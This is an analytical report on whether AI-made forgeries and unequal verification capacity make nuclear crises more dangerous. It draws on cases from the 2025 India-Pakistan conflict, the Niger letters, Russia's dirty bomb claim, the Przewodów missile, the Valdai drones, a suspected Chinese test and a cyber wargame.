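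Results are similar for fakes that circulated online in 2024. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) report in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* that three open-source detectors were right 61 to 69 percent of the time and the best commercial one 82 percent. They then reached 81 percent by better tuning a simple open-source method, so an expensive product may offer little advantage. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that commercial detectors are markedly less accurate on such material than vendors advertise, which matters to any government that buys one in a hurry. Forgers can also evade detectors, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which merely degrading a file's quality defeated most open-source ones.

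Videos from the newest generators are even harder to detect. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on 2,420 synthetic clips from seven generators and 271 real ones. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would score 50 percent. Two detectors that scored 94.3 and 92.3 percent on an older collection scored 49.8 and 63.1 percent on this one. The best of the nine scored 69.7 percent.

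People recognized 52.6 percent of the fake videos, which the researchers call close to chance, but they also recognized 76 percent of the real ones. If half the videos were fake, people would be right about 64 percent of the time, about as often as the best detector when it makes both kinds of error at the same rate.

If a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a video is fake, and the best of these detectors flags it as fake, the chance rises to only 31 percent. With a detector that is right 82 percent of the time on both real and fake videos, it rises to 53 percent. Neither result would justify ignoring a video that appeared to show preparations for a nuclear attack.

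These figures probably understate what a well-equipped intelligence service can do. The nine detectors were trained on the 2019 collection, and Yang and colleagues gained about 10 percentage points by training on newer material. A service can retrain its detectors every month and combine them with its own sensors and archives.

### Who could check quickly

Detection software is probably the part of verification capacity that varies least between states. Shykula and colleagues used detectors that anyone can download, so Pakistan can run them as easily as the United States. States differ more in their satellites, archives of genuine recordings, and overnight staff.

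On those measures the United States is strongest, followed by China. The US military's research agency, DARPA, has funded media forensics since the 2010s, and Yang and most of his colleagues work at Fudan University in Shanghai. Russia, Britain, France and Israel probably come next, and India has a government fact-checking unit. Governments do not publish how long their checks take, so this ranking is a judgment based on equipment and institutions.

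Pakistan seems to respond more slowly. Shahwana Binte Sohail of CISS, a research center in Islamabad, wrote in August 2026 that official replies often come after a false story has taken hold, and she called for a real-time verification cell under the country's cyber command. North Korea and Iran have disclosed nothing comparable.

Mishra, writing for the European Leadership Network, comes closest to saying that unequal ability to verify information is itself dangerous. She warns that "asymmetries in understanding the authenticity of information" among states and their publics could create mistrust and distort decisions. But she gives the idea one sentence, and her main concern is that leaders everywhere will lack the tools or time to tell real information from fake.

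### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On May 7, 2025, India attacked targets in Pakistan in response to the killing of 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir two weeks earlier. Air, missile and drone attacks continued until a ceasefire on May 10. According to Beaty, the material that flooded social media included AI-made satellite images, fabricated strike footage and a fake recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert.

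The recording was potentially the most dangerous of these because a genuine signal made it more plausible. On May 10 Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defense minister then denied that any meeting was scheduled. An Indian analyst who heard the fake that morning could not have dismissed it as absurd. Still, no public account shows that the recording reached either country's leaders or changed the alert status of any force.

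A better-known fake showed the Pakistani military's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter aircraft. Several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. It could not have fooled Pakistan's commanders, who knew how many aircraft they had lost, and India's air force had its own radar records.

At least one forgery reached a senior decision-maker. Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called the Pakistan Air Force the undisputed king of the skies. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn established that the front page was fake. The fighting was over by then, so the mistake was merely embarrassing, but it shows that a forgery can get past a foreign minister's staff if they want to believe it.

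Chatbots could also mislead people who used them to check footage. Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, misidentified an old video from Khartoum airport in Sudan as footage of a missile strike on the Nur Khan air base in Pakistan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

Sohail thinks governments had time to verify claims in 2025 because people still made much of the false material by hand or recycled it. She expects them to have less time in the next crisis. By her account, forgers used AI in 2026 to make videos in which top commanders appeared to comment on delicate matters in the region.

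### The rumor about Kirana Hills

The most alarming nuclear story of the conflict did not depend on AI. On May 10 India struck an air base at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills. Pakistan tested nuclear weapon designs there in the 1980s without a nuclear explosion, and some researchers think it stores warheads in the hills. Social media users claimed that an Indian missile had hit a bunker there and released radiation. They cited videos of smoke, the flight path of an aircraft supposedly equipped to measure radiation, and a forged official bulletin about a leak.

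On May 12 an Indian air marshal, A. K. Bharti, told reporters that India had not hit the hills. A few days later the IAEA said that, according to the information available to it, there had been no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. Because the agency belongs to neither side, its statement was probably the most credible evidence available to the public. But its inspectors do not visit Pakistan's weapons sites, and the agency had to rely on information from governments and other sources.

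Anyone who can measure radiation is hard to fool with a fake release. Air filters collect radioactive particles, and a laboratory can identify the isotopes. But plutonium from a damaged bunker would mostly settle close by, so detectors in another country might miss it.

The rumor reached officials, since reporters put it to the Indian air force and the US State Department. There is no sign that it changed a military decision, partly because it spread mostly after the ceasefire. Pakistan had the most to fear from the rumor but could also check it most easily, by calling its own guards, even if it lacked good satellites. A state can usually verify claims about its own territory better than its rival can, so a forger who wants to frighten a weak state would do better to fake something inside its stronger rival.

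In July 2025 the open-source analyst Damien Symon published satellite imagery from June that he interpreted as showing an impact on one of the hills. If he is right, a weapon did land there, whether or not India intended it, and outsiders took about two months to find out. An impact would not be evidence of a leak, however.

### Synthetic imagery in the war with Iran

AI-generated content made up only a small share of the misleading material early in the Israel-Hamas war, according to Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*. In the 2026 war with Iran, by contrast, journalists and fact-checkers called the volume of AI content unprecedented, according to Alimardani and Rigot's *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026). A pro-China account shared a fake image of an American refueling aircraft shot down in Iraq, and millions of people saw a fake video of an Israeli F-35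 being shot down, according to GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*. The Cipher Brief's *The last undefended perimeter* counts more than 110 synthetic videos that Iran aimed at Western audiences that spring.

These fakes were propaganda for the public. The American and Israeli air forces know which of their aircraft have returned, so such a video can hardly deceive the government it is about. It could mislead a third government that has to judge who is winning. At the time, uninvolved governments were also losing access to recent commercial satellite images, which made it harder for them to check such claims themselves.

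In the spring of 2026, the US military planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report falsely warned that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned boarding, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

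This is the only case here in which fabricated intelligence set military plans in motion. It was a written report from an official source, which readers had much less reason to doubt than a clip on X. It contained no fake video, and no enemy had planted it. The United States has more ways of checking a ship's cargo than any other country, but these are of little use until someone decides that a report needs checking, and US officials found the mistake only at the last moment.

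Biddle's title exaggerates, since boarding a merchant ship falls far short of war. The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. The incident caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting. The 2026 boarding would have been riskier because the United States was already at war in the region.

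### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a liar gains when genuine evidence can be dismissed as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in 2018. In June 2023, two months into Sudan's civil war, someone leaked a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol and others making damaging remarks. Ardol said AI had produced it, but the recording was authentic (Mohamed, 2025, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*).

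Ardol's lie did not work very well. Mohamed analyzed 105 of the most popular comments on his statement and found that 91.4 percent distrusted it and 1.9 percent believed it. She also studied reactions to a recording in which a cloned voice of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. Of those commenters, 9.4 percent trusted the post and 82.1 percent did not. Few of the doubters mentioned AI. Most objected to the person who had posted the recording or defended the general, so their politics seem to have mattered more than their ability to detect a fake. Popular comments on X are a poor sample of opinion in a country at war, but the study suggests that claiming a recording is a deepfake does not always work.

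Some Iranians dismissed genuine evidence of an attack without prompting from the government that carried it out. On February 28, 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some Iranian opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, though investigators verified it as authentic. Alimardani and Rigot attribute part of the disbelief to the Iranian state's own record of lying. The same distrust affected safety warnings during the June 2025 war, when many Iranians could not tell whether Israeli evacuation notices were real.

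The Cipher Brief's *When deepfakes become doctrine* argues that Iran spreads obvious fakes on purpose, so that people will also doubt authentic evidence. A denial that a photograph is genuine, like a denial of attack, gives a careful observer no information by itself. The observer's confidence depends on how common fakes are. If 2 percent of such photographs are fake, an observer can be 98 percent confident in a new one before running any tests. If 30 percent are fake, confidence drops to 70 percent, which may be too low to act on. Governments that cannot run their own tests lose the most confidence, and in a nuclear crisis they might ignore a genuine photograph of a rival's preparations or a genuine reassurance.

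### Lin's scenarios and Dumbacher's warning

In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (March 2026), Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, makes the broadest case that AI forgeries could lead to nuclear escalation. He argues that AI makes it easy to produce false material in enormous volumes, which overloads analysts and leaves leaders less time to think. In a passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), he writes that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists his three hypothetical scenarios as a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe.

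The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan does not support the claim that fakes mislead governments. Fakes spread widely in both countries, but neither government is known to have trusted a viral clip over its own intelligence. The claim that fakes overload analysts is harder to test, because when an exhausted analyst misses something, there is little evidence of it.

Both governments in a Taiwan crisis would have many satellites, so a forged image of an invasion fleet or a missile brigade would probably be exposed quickly. The case of the Chinese ship suggests that both would be more vulnerable to errors in their own reporting than to forgeries. Slovic and Lin (2026) similarly argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could cause a nuclear war without any malicious intent, by speeding up escalation and swamping leaders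 with information.

The North Korean scenario best fits the argument about unequal capacity, because North Korea, with a single imaging satellite, could do little to check a fake video of American bombers preparing to take off. The cases from 2025 and 2026 do not test the argument, because Iran, the country in them least able to verify intelligence, has not disclosed what its leaders saw or believed.

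In the NATO scenario, a forger would hardly need AI, because an exercise supplies genuine pictures of moving troops and aircraft that need only a false caption. Russia used this method in October 2022, when it accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. In an article that Drollette (2026) introduces in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, Polina Sinovets argues that the campaign was meant to justify Russia's own possible use of a nuclear weapon. One photograph that Russia's foreign ministry published as evidence came from Slovenia's radioactive waste agency and dated from 2010, as the Slovenian government pointed out. The false claim reached Western governments directly, and they rejected it.

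In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Erin Dumbacher (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations is more concerned with how a forgery could reach an American president. She notes that officials checking a missile warning may consult social media and foreign news as well as satellites. The president also sees deepfakes on a personal phone, sometimes reposts them, and can order a nuclear launch without consulting anyone. She also worries that AI systems used to interpret warning data could report an attack that is not happening, and that advisers with little training would defer to those systems.

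President Trump has reposted AI-generated videos, so the first half of this route clearly exists, but there is no public evidence that any of them led to a military decision. Her concern about AI inside the government has more support, because the false report about the Chinese ship appeared within months of her article.

A deepfake could be dangerous without convincing anyone that missiles were in the air, because it could make leaders more likely to believe a false alarm. With the warning sensor described earlier, a single alarm implies a 49 percent chance of attack if leaders put the chance at 1 percent beforehand, and an 83 percent chance if they put it at 5 percent. A fake video of a rival's leader threatening war might raise their initial estimate from 1 to 5 percent. This is an unlikely route to war, though, because a false alarm would have to occur before anyone exposed the video.

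Dumbacher wants to keep AI out of early warning and to label intelligence that AI has generated or altered. She also suggests requiring time for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind a launch decision. She argues that the United States can put accuracy before speed because it could still retaliate after an attack. Waiting would be riskier for Pakistan and North Korea, and they have fewer ways to check the information while they wait.

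## When one government must convince another

A government that has worked out whether a claim is true may still have to convince a rival that fears an attack, or an ally deciding how to respond. Words alone do little to persuade them because, as Fearon argued, a guilty state would issue the same denial as an innocent one. Evidence can be more convincing, but the best evidence often comes from a secret source, and showing it may reveal that source.

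### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to expose another state's violations but hold back because disclosing the evidence would reveal how they got it. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, they weigh the political gains from proving a rival's guilt or one's own innocence ("incrimination benefits") against the harm that follows when others learn what a state knows and change their behavior ("adaptation costs"). A state faces a dilemma only when both are substantial.

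In October 1962 the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which exposed a broken Soviet promise and united other governments against the deployment. In a March 1963 memo, the CIA complained that the publicity had revealed so much about American methods that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its secret nuclear program. They kept the evidence private, even though they recognized that publishing it would help other countries act against the program.

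In a nuclear crisis, a government may need to reveal some of its most valuable secrets to prove its innocence. Suppose a missile rises from the ocean and a rival suspects an American submarine. The United States could disprove this most clearly by disclosing the position of every American submarine within range, but that would give up the secrecy that protects them. The dilemma is milder when the evidence comes from a sensor that the rival already knows about or cannot hide from. For example, a government that can make its case with a commercial satellite image reveals almost nothing.

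A government can compromise by publishing its conclusion and withholding the evidence, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson find that other governments cannot test a conclusion without the details, and know that whoever publishes it usually has a stake in the outcome. Sharing the raw evidence only with close friends doesn't solve the problem, because the United States might trust Britain and Australia with it but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

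Suppose observers think an accusation is as likely to be true as false. If a hostile government would make the accusation 90 percent of the time when it was true and 60 percent of the time when it was false, hearing it raises their estimate of its truth only from 50 to 60 percent. If a neutral examiner would confirm a true accusation 90 percent of the time and a false one 5 percent of the time, its confirmation raises the estimate from 50 to about 95 percent.

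Carnegie and Carson therefore propose that states share secret evidence with international organizations that can protect it. A state gives its evidence to a few vetted experts, who check it against other sources and publish a conclusion without the secret details. The organization has to keep secrets and have a reputation for technical judgment, which it earns partly by rejecting faulty information. Its security need not be perfect. Members of one organization expected a few states to break into some of its systems, but the systems still kept most others out. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers shared intelligence critical to verifying arms control, though he sees risks for both the organization and the agency that supplies the intelligence.

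An outside examiner sees only the evidence that states choose to submit. Governments readily submit evidence against rivals but withhold evidence against themselves and their allies, and outsiders rarely know what is missing. A state with few satellites of its own may suspect that even an honest examiner has seen only its enemy's evidence.

### The Niger letters

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a small examiner corrected the intelligence of a much larger state. The CIA reported in October 2001 that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. Letters purporting to document the deal reached Washington a year later. The State Department's intelligence bureau suspected almost at once that they were fake, according to Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence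 Failures*. The bureau twice warned the CIA in January 2003, and a CIA officer discovered only then that the agency had no copies of the letters. About two weeks later, President Bush, citing the British government, told Congress that Iraq had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa.

On February 4 the CIA sent copies of the letters to American diplomats in Vienna and New York, with a note saying that they could pass the information to the IAEA. The diplomats took this as permission to hand over the letters themselves, which a declassified State Department memo, released by the Justice Department, describes as odd. They may have misunderstood the note, but sharing the letters was fortunate because a scrubbed summary would have hidden the signs of forgery.

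The IAEA compared the letters' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, according to VOA. One letter, on the paper of a 1980s military government, was dated October 2000 and had the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years. Another had a presidential signature that sources described to CNN (2003) as "childlike". An official American account, excerpted in *Niger Uranium, Some Background II* (2005), says that the agency recognized the forgery immediately. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council about the forgery on March 7, 31 days after the CIA sent the copies. The CIA did not dispute the finding in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written four days later.

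The IAEA has no spies or satellites, but it had genuine letters to compare with the forgeries and no earlier reports of its own to defend. One part of the American government had reached the same conclusion about five months earlier, so the United States could detect the forgery but failed to get the finding to the people who needed it. ElBaradei's proof changed the CIA's view of the letters within days, but it did not change American policy, because the letters were only one part of the case for war. The invasion began less than two weeks after he spoke.

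### Russia's dirty bomb claim

On October 23, 2022, Russia's defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and claimed that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb. The United States, Britain and France rejected the claim as "transparently false" the same day, according to CSIS's *Six Days in October*. Their officials worried that Russia wanted a pretext for using a nuclear weapon.

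Ukraine asked the IAEA to inspect the three sites that Russia had made allegations about. IAEA (2022) reported that its inspectors had unfettered access and found no indications of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. They also took environmental samples, which can reveal traces of past work. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA finds no evidence of Ukraine building a 'dirty bomb'* (2022) reported the result on November 3, eleven days after Shoigu's calls.

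Ukraine's invitation was itself informative, because a government hiding a bomb in the suspected buildings would take a serious risk by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors' finding covered only three sites. A dirty bomb can be made with radioactive material from a hospital or factory instead of uranium or plutonium, so no inspection could have ruled one out across the whole country.

The IAEA's result also came too late to affect the crisis, six days after Russia's last explicit warning of a Ukrainian dirty bomb on October 28. CSIS lists five possible reasons for Russia's campaign, including preparation for nuclear use and sincere fear of a Ukrainian bomb, and thinks much of the evidence fits either of those two. Asked whether Russia was preparing to use such a weapon itself, Biden said of the false-flag theory, "I don't know".

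If Russian leaders feared a Ukrainian bomb, inspections might have reassured them. On October 27, Putin himself urged the IAEA to inspect, according to Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity*. If they wanted a pretext, inspections could only weaken it by giving undecided governments a reason to reject it. American officials later credited pressure from India and China with helping to deter Putin. But India's defense minister had already told Shoigu on October 26 that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons. India could give that warning without waiting for inspectors because it applied regardless of who was telling the truth.

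The finding did not stop Russia from repeating the accusation. In February 2026 a Russian intelligence service accused Britain and France of considering giving Ukraine nuclear weapons, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that the plans involved "at minimum, a dirty bomb". According to *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (Liang 2026), Russia's most senior officials have not taken up this claim as they did the one in 2022.

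### The missile at Przewodów

On November 15, 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the border. President Zelensky blamed Russia, which denied it. A Russian attack on Poland could have drawn NATO into the war. Fragments alone could not show who fired the missile, because both armies used Soviet-designed weapons.

Radar data was more useful. A NATO official quoted in WISH-TV's *US declines to comment on reports 'Russian made' missile that struck Poland* said that an allied aircraft over Poland had tracked the missile and that NATO and Poland had the radar tracks. The next day, NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said that a Ukrainian air defense missile had probably caused the explosion and that it did not have the characteristics of an attack. BBC (2022) had summarized his remarks by 12:24 GMT, so NATO reached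 this assessment in less than a day. Poland had reportedly been considering that morning whether to request formal consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, but it did not request them.

NATO's members were arming Ukraine, so its finding was easier to believe because it cleared Russia and embarrassed Ukraine. Suppose NATO would blame a Ukrainian missile 80 percent of the time when one was responsible and 2 percent of the time when the missile was Russian. An observer who began 50 percent confident that the missile was Ukrainian would then become 98 percent confident. But NATO also had a reason to prefer an accident, since a Russian attack would have forced it to decide whether to fight. A skeptic who raised the 2 percent to 20 for that reason would become only 80 percent confident.

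Publishing the radar tracks could have answered that skeptic. Stoltenberg declined to discuss details, partly because allies had not yet decided how many they could reveal. Ukraine's foreign minister had called the air defense explanation a Russian conspiracy theory. *Deficiencies of Ukraine's air defence* (Wilk and Żochowski, 2022) describes how information from Poland and the United States then began to shift Kyiv's position. By November 17 Zelensky said he did not know exactly what had happened, though he still thought the missile was Russian. His government asked for access to the site and to its partners' data. CEPA's *NATO Next Time a Missile Hits Poland* praised much of NATO's response but recommended that the alliance and Ukraine do the forensic work and publish it together.

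Ten months later Poland's prosecutor general announced that an expert report "categorically" identified the missile as Ukrainian (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian missile fell in Przewodów in 2022* (2023)). According to a Polish newspaper's account, summarized in Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil*, investigators concluded that Ukraine had fired two S-300 missiles at the Russian barrage, and that one hit its target while the other flew on and failed to self-destruct. The prosecutor general complained that Ukraine had not cooperated, and Poland later suspended the inquiry while waiting for Ukrainian answers, according to UNN's *Poland suspends investigation into missile crash in Przewodow village*.

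Ukraine's motives are disputed. In 2025 Poland's former president Andrzej Duda said Zelensky had pressed Warsaw to blame Russia, which Duda took as an attempt to pull Poland into the war. His claim appears in Hungarian Conservative's *Poland's Ex-President Duda Exposes How Ukraine Tries to Pull Allies into War*, a source hostile to Ukraine. But in the first hours, Ukrainian leaders under bombardment could easily have believed the missile was Russian.

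### The drones at Valdai

Three years later, on December 29, 2025, Russia's foreign minister said that Ukraine had sent drones to attack Putin's residence near Valdai, in the Novgorod region northwest of Moscow. No neutral body was responsible for examining the accusation. Putin told Trump about the alleged attack by phone the same day. Trump said he was "very angry" but conceded that the attack might not have happened, according to CP24's *CIA assesses Ukraine was not targeting a Putin residence in drone attack* (2026).

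The Kremlin at first offered no evidence, but on December 31 the defense ministry published a map of 91 drones. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian Defence Ministry provides evidence for alleged Ukrainian drone strike* (2025) reports that air defenses supposedly shot down 49 over Bryansk (on the Ukrainian border), one over Smolensk and 41 over Novgorod. The ministry did not explain how it knew that drones destroyed hundreds of kilometers away had been heading for Valdai. Kyiv Post's *Moscow Vows to Provide Evidence After US Rejects Claim* reports that fourteen residents of a nearby town said they heard nothing that night.

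On the day the map appeared, CIA director John Ratcliffe told Trump that Ukraine had not targeted the residence. An American official said the target was a military site elsewhere in the Novgorod region, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Finds Ukraine Did Not Attack Putin's Valdai Residence* (2026). The head of Russia's military intelligence then gave the US military attaché's office a controller, which he said came from a downed drone, and decoded data about the drone's route. Russia's defense ministry assumed this would "remove any questions", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia claims it handed US "evidence" of attempted Ukrainian strike* (2026).

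The controller could not have settled much because, on the American account, Ukrainian drones were flying toward Novgorod, and proving that a part came from one of them would not show its target. The route data could help show the target, but Russia had held it for days, and people who can decode a file may be able to alter it. On January 4 Trump told reporters, "We don't believe that happened, now that we've been able to check" (Superville and Madhani (2026), in *'Something happened nearby'*).

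The American finding was also stripped of detail. Anonymous officials supplied the conclusion, the CIA declined to comment, and Washington published no evidence. The finding was more credible than the Russian claim mainly because Trump was mediating between the two countries and had at first believed Putin. But for two days Trump, who had the best-equipped intelligence services in the world, seemed to believe an accusation that those services then rejected.

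On January 9 Russia fired an Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile, at a target near Lviv in western Ukraine. Chronicle.lu's *Russia says it fired its Oreshnik hypersonic missile at Ukraine* reported no suggestion that it carried a nuclear warhead. Russia's defense ministry called the strike a response to the alleged Valdai attack, though Trump had publicly rejected that allegation five days earlier. ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) interprets the strike as probably a signal to allies who were discussing sending troops to Ukraine. If so, the accusation was useful to Moscow whether or not Washington believed it.

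### A suspected Chinese nuclear test

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before making the accusation.

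The natural neutral examiner was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of sensors. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports two statements by its head, Robert Floyd. On the day of the accusation, he said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. On February 17, the day an American official gave 9:18 GMT as the time of the alleged test, Floyd said the network had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. The statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first might have thought the organization had cleared China.

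In the second, CTBTO (2026) explained that the network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so their cause could not be assessed with confidence from this data alone. Decoupling could hide even a sizable test from the network. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which estimated that decoupling in rock reduces apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons.

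The location does not settle the question either. The two sets of coordinates that Floyd gave are well away from China's Lop Nur test site and about 59 kilometers apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion. But NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could not determine the location precisely. It also found strong compressional waves, which an explosion might produce, but said that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. A seismologist interviewed for Connecticut Public (2026) likewise thought a natural event possible, because the signal was weak and came from a single station.

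Both governments may have had better evidence. American aircraft can collect radioactive particles that leak from a test, and American agencies might have intercepted conversations among Chinese weapons scientists. When *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* appeared, officials had not said whether they had such evidence. If they did, they faced a typical disclosure dilemma. The article quotes the geophysicist Paul Richards, who thinks China's large network of seismometers, mostly closed to foreigners, must have data that could settle the matter. If China did not conduct a test, it would gain from publishing the data, but it might not want to show rivals how well its network works.

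On-site inspection, the method that helped Ukraine, was unavailable. The treaty allows it only after entering into force, which requires ratification by 44 specific states. Nine of them, including China and the United States, have not ratified. Neither government changed its position after the CTBTO's statement.

The accusation that China had tested secretly may have done some harm even if it was true. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken a rule by showing that more states break it than people thought and by making the violators look more threatening. A government that hears the accusation has one more reason to test.

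### When proof changed minds

| Claim | Examiner | Time to a finding | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was buying uranium from Niger | IAEA | 31 days from the CIA's note to the announcement | CIA accepted it; invasion went ahead |
| Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb | IAEA | 11 days | No visible change; Russia's warnings had already stopped |
| Russia fired the missile that hit Przewodów | NATO and Poland | Under a day | Allies held back; Ukraine became less certain |
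| Ukraine attacked Putin's residence | CIA | 2 days in private, 6 in public | Trump changed his mind; Russia still retaliated |
| China tested a nuclear device in 2020 | CTBTO | 11 days, inconclusive | None |

Proof was most persuasive to people who had a decision to make and little invested in the claim. NATO governments wanted to know whether Russia had attacked Poland because they might have had to act on the answer. Trump was angry about Valdai but had not based a policy on the claim. The accusers were much harder to persuade. In the two cases where Russia was the accuser, its later conduct did not visibly depend on what anyone had found.

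The speed of an examination mattered as much as the examiner's neutrality. The fastest examiners were interested parties that already had the data, while the IAEA had to wait for letters or send inspectors to buildings. A neutral examiner could help in a crisis that lasts for weeks, but none of these five findings would have come soon enough to help a leader facing a missile warning.

The cases support the premise that the side with better intelligence may fail to persuade the other, but only indirectly, because none of them involved a poorly equipped nuclear state that feared an attack. The closest parallel is Ukraine after Przewodów. It depended on its partners for the radar tracks, asked to see their data and remained unconvinced by their conclusion. But Ukraine also had its own launch records, which could have shown whether one of its missiles had gone astray, so its doubts may have come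 more from its interests than from a lack of information.

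## Whether better verification makes crises safer

Raising the weaker side's capacity to verify intelligence might not make nuclear crises safer, even if unequal capacity makes them more dangerous. A government that is surer of its information may act more boldly, and a rival that learns of the improvement may change its own plans. There is also evidence that rivals fight less when even one of them can watch the other from space. The dispute that caused the crisis may matter more than any information the two governments get from their sensors.

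### Confidence in a cyber wargame

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested whether doubt or confidence is the greater danger by running a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the milder of two scenarios, an equally strong neighbor incited an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the severe one, the neighbor invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

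The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a way to hack the neighbor's nuclear command system that would probably stop the neighbor from launching for an unknown length of time. Some were exposed, meaning that the neighbor had an exploit against them. Some had an exploit and were exposed, and the rest had no exploit and were not exposed.

| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
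|---|---|---|
| Exploit, not exposed | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and exposed | 38% | 11% |
| Exposed, no exploit | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis, and the percentages for the severe one represent few teams. If about 28 teams in each position played it, the 21 and 11 percent that used nuclear weapons were six and three teams. That gap could easily be chance, but the gap between teams with and without an exploit probably is not. If the exploit made no difference, the probability that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons would have had one is about 1 in 700.

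Most players who used the exploit wanted to limit the neighbor's ability to launch a nuclear attack. In the severe crisis, 43 teams went further and planned to attack the neighbor's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans relied on hacking its command system. Nineteen combined the hack with other attacks, such as air strikes. Just over 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans. The researchers had described the exploit and the exposure in almost identical, hedged language, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the exposure.

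The exposed teams were more cautious. Among players whose teams were exposed and had no exploit, 60 percent in the milder crisis and 48 percent in the severe one said exposure made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted their own weapons would work. But several exposed teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating launch or delegating it to lower commanders. One told its commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a computer fault mistaken for a hack could start a nuclear war without any leader checking the report.

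The game varied cyber access to command systems, not the ability to verify intelligence. No team received a doubtful missile warning, had to decide whether a recording was genuine, or faced a live opponent who reacted to its moves. The exposed teams also had a reason for restraint that a state with poor sensors lacks, because such a state's missiles may work even when it cannot check a warning. The game therefore does not show that governments unable to verify intelligence will be cautious.

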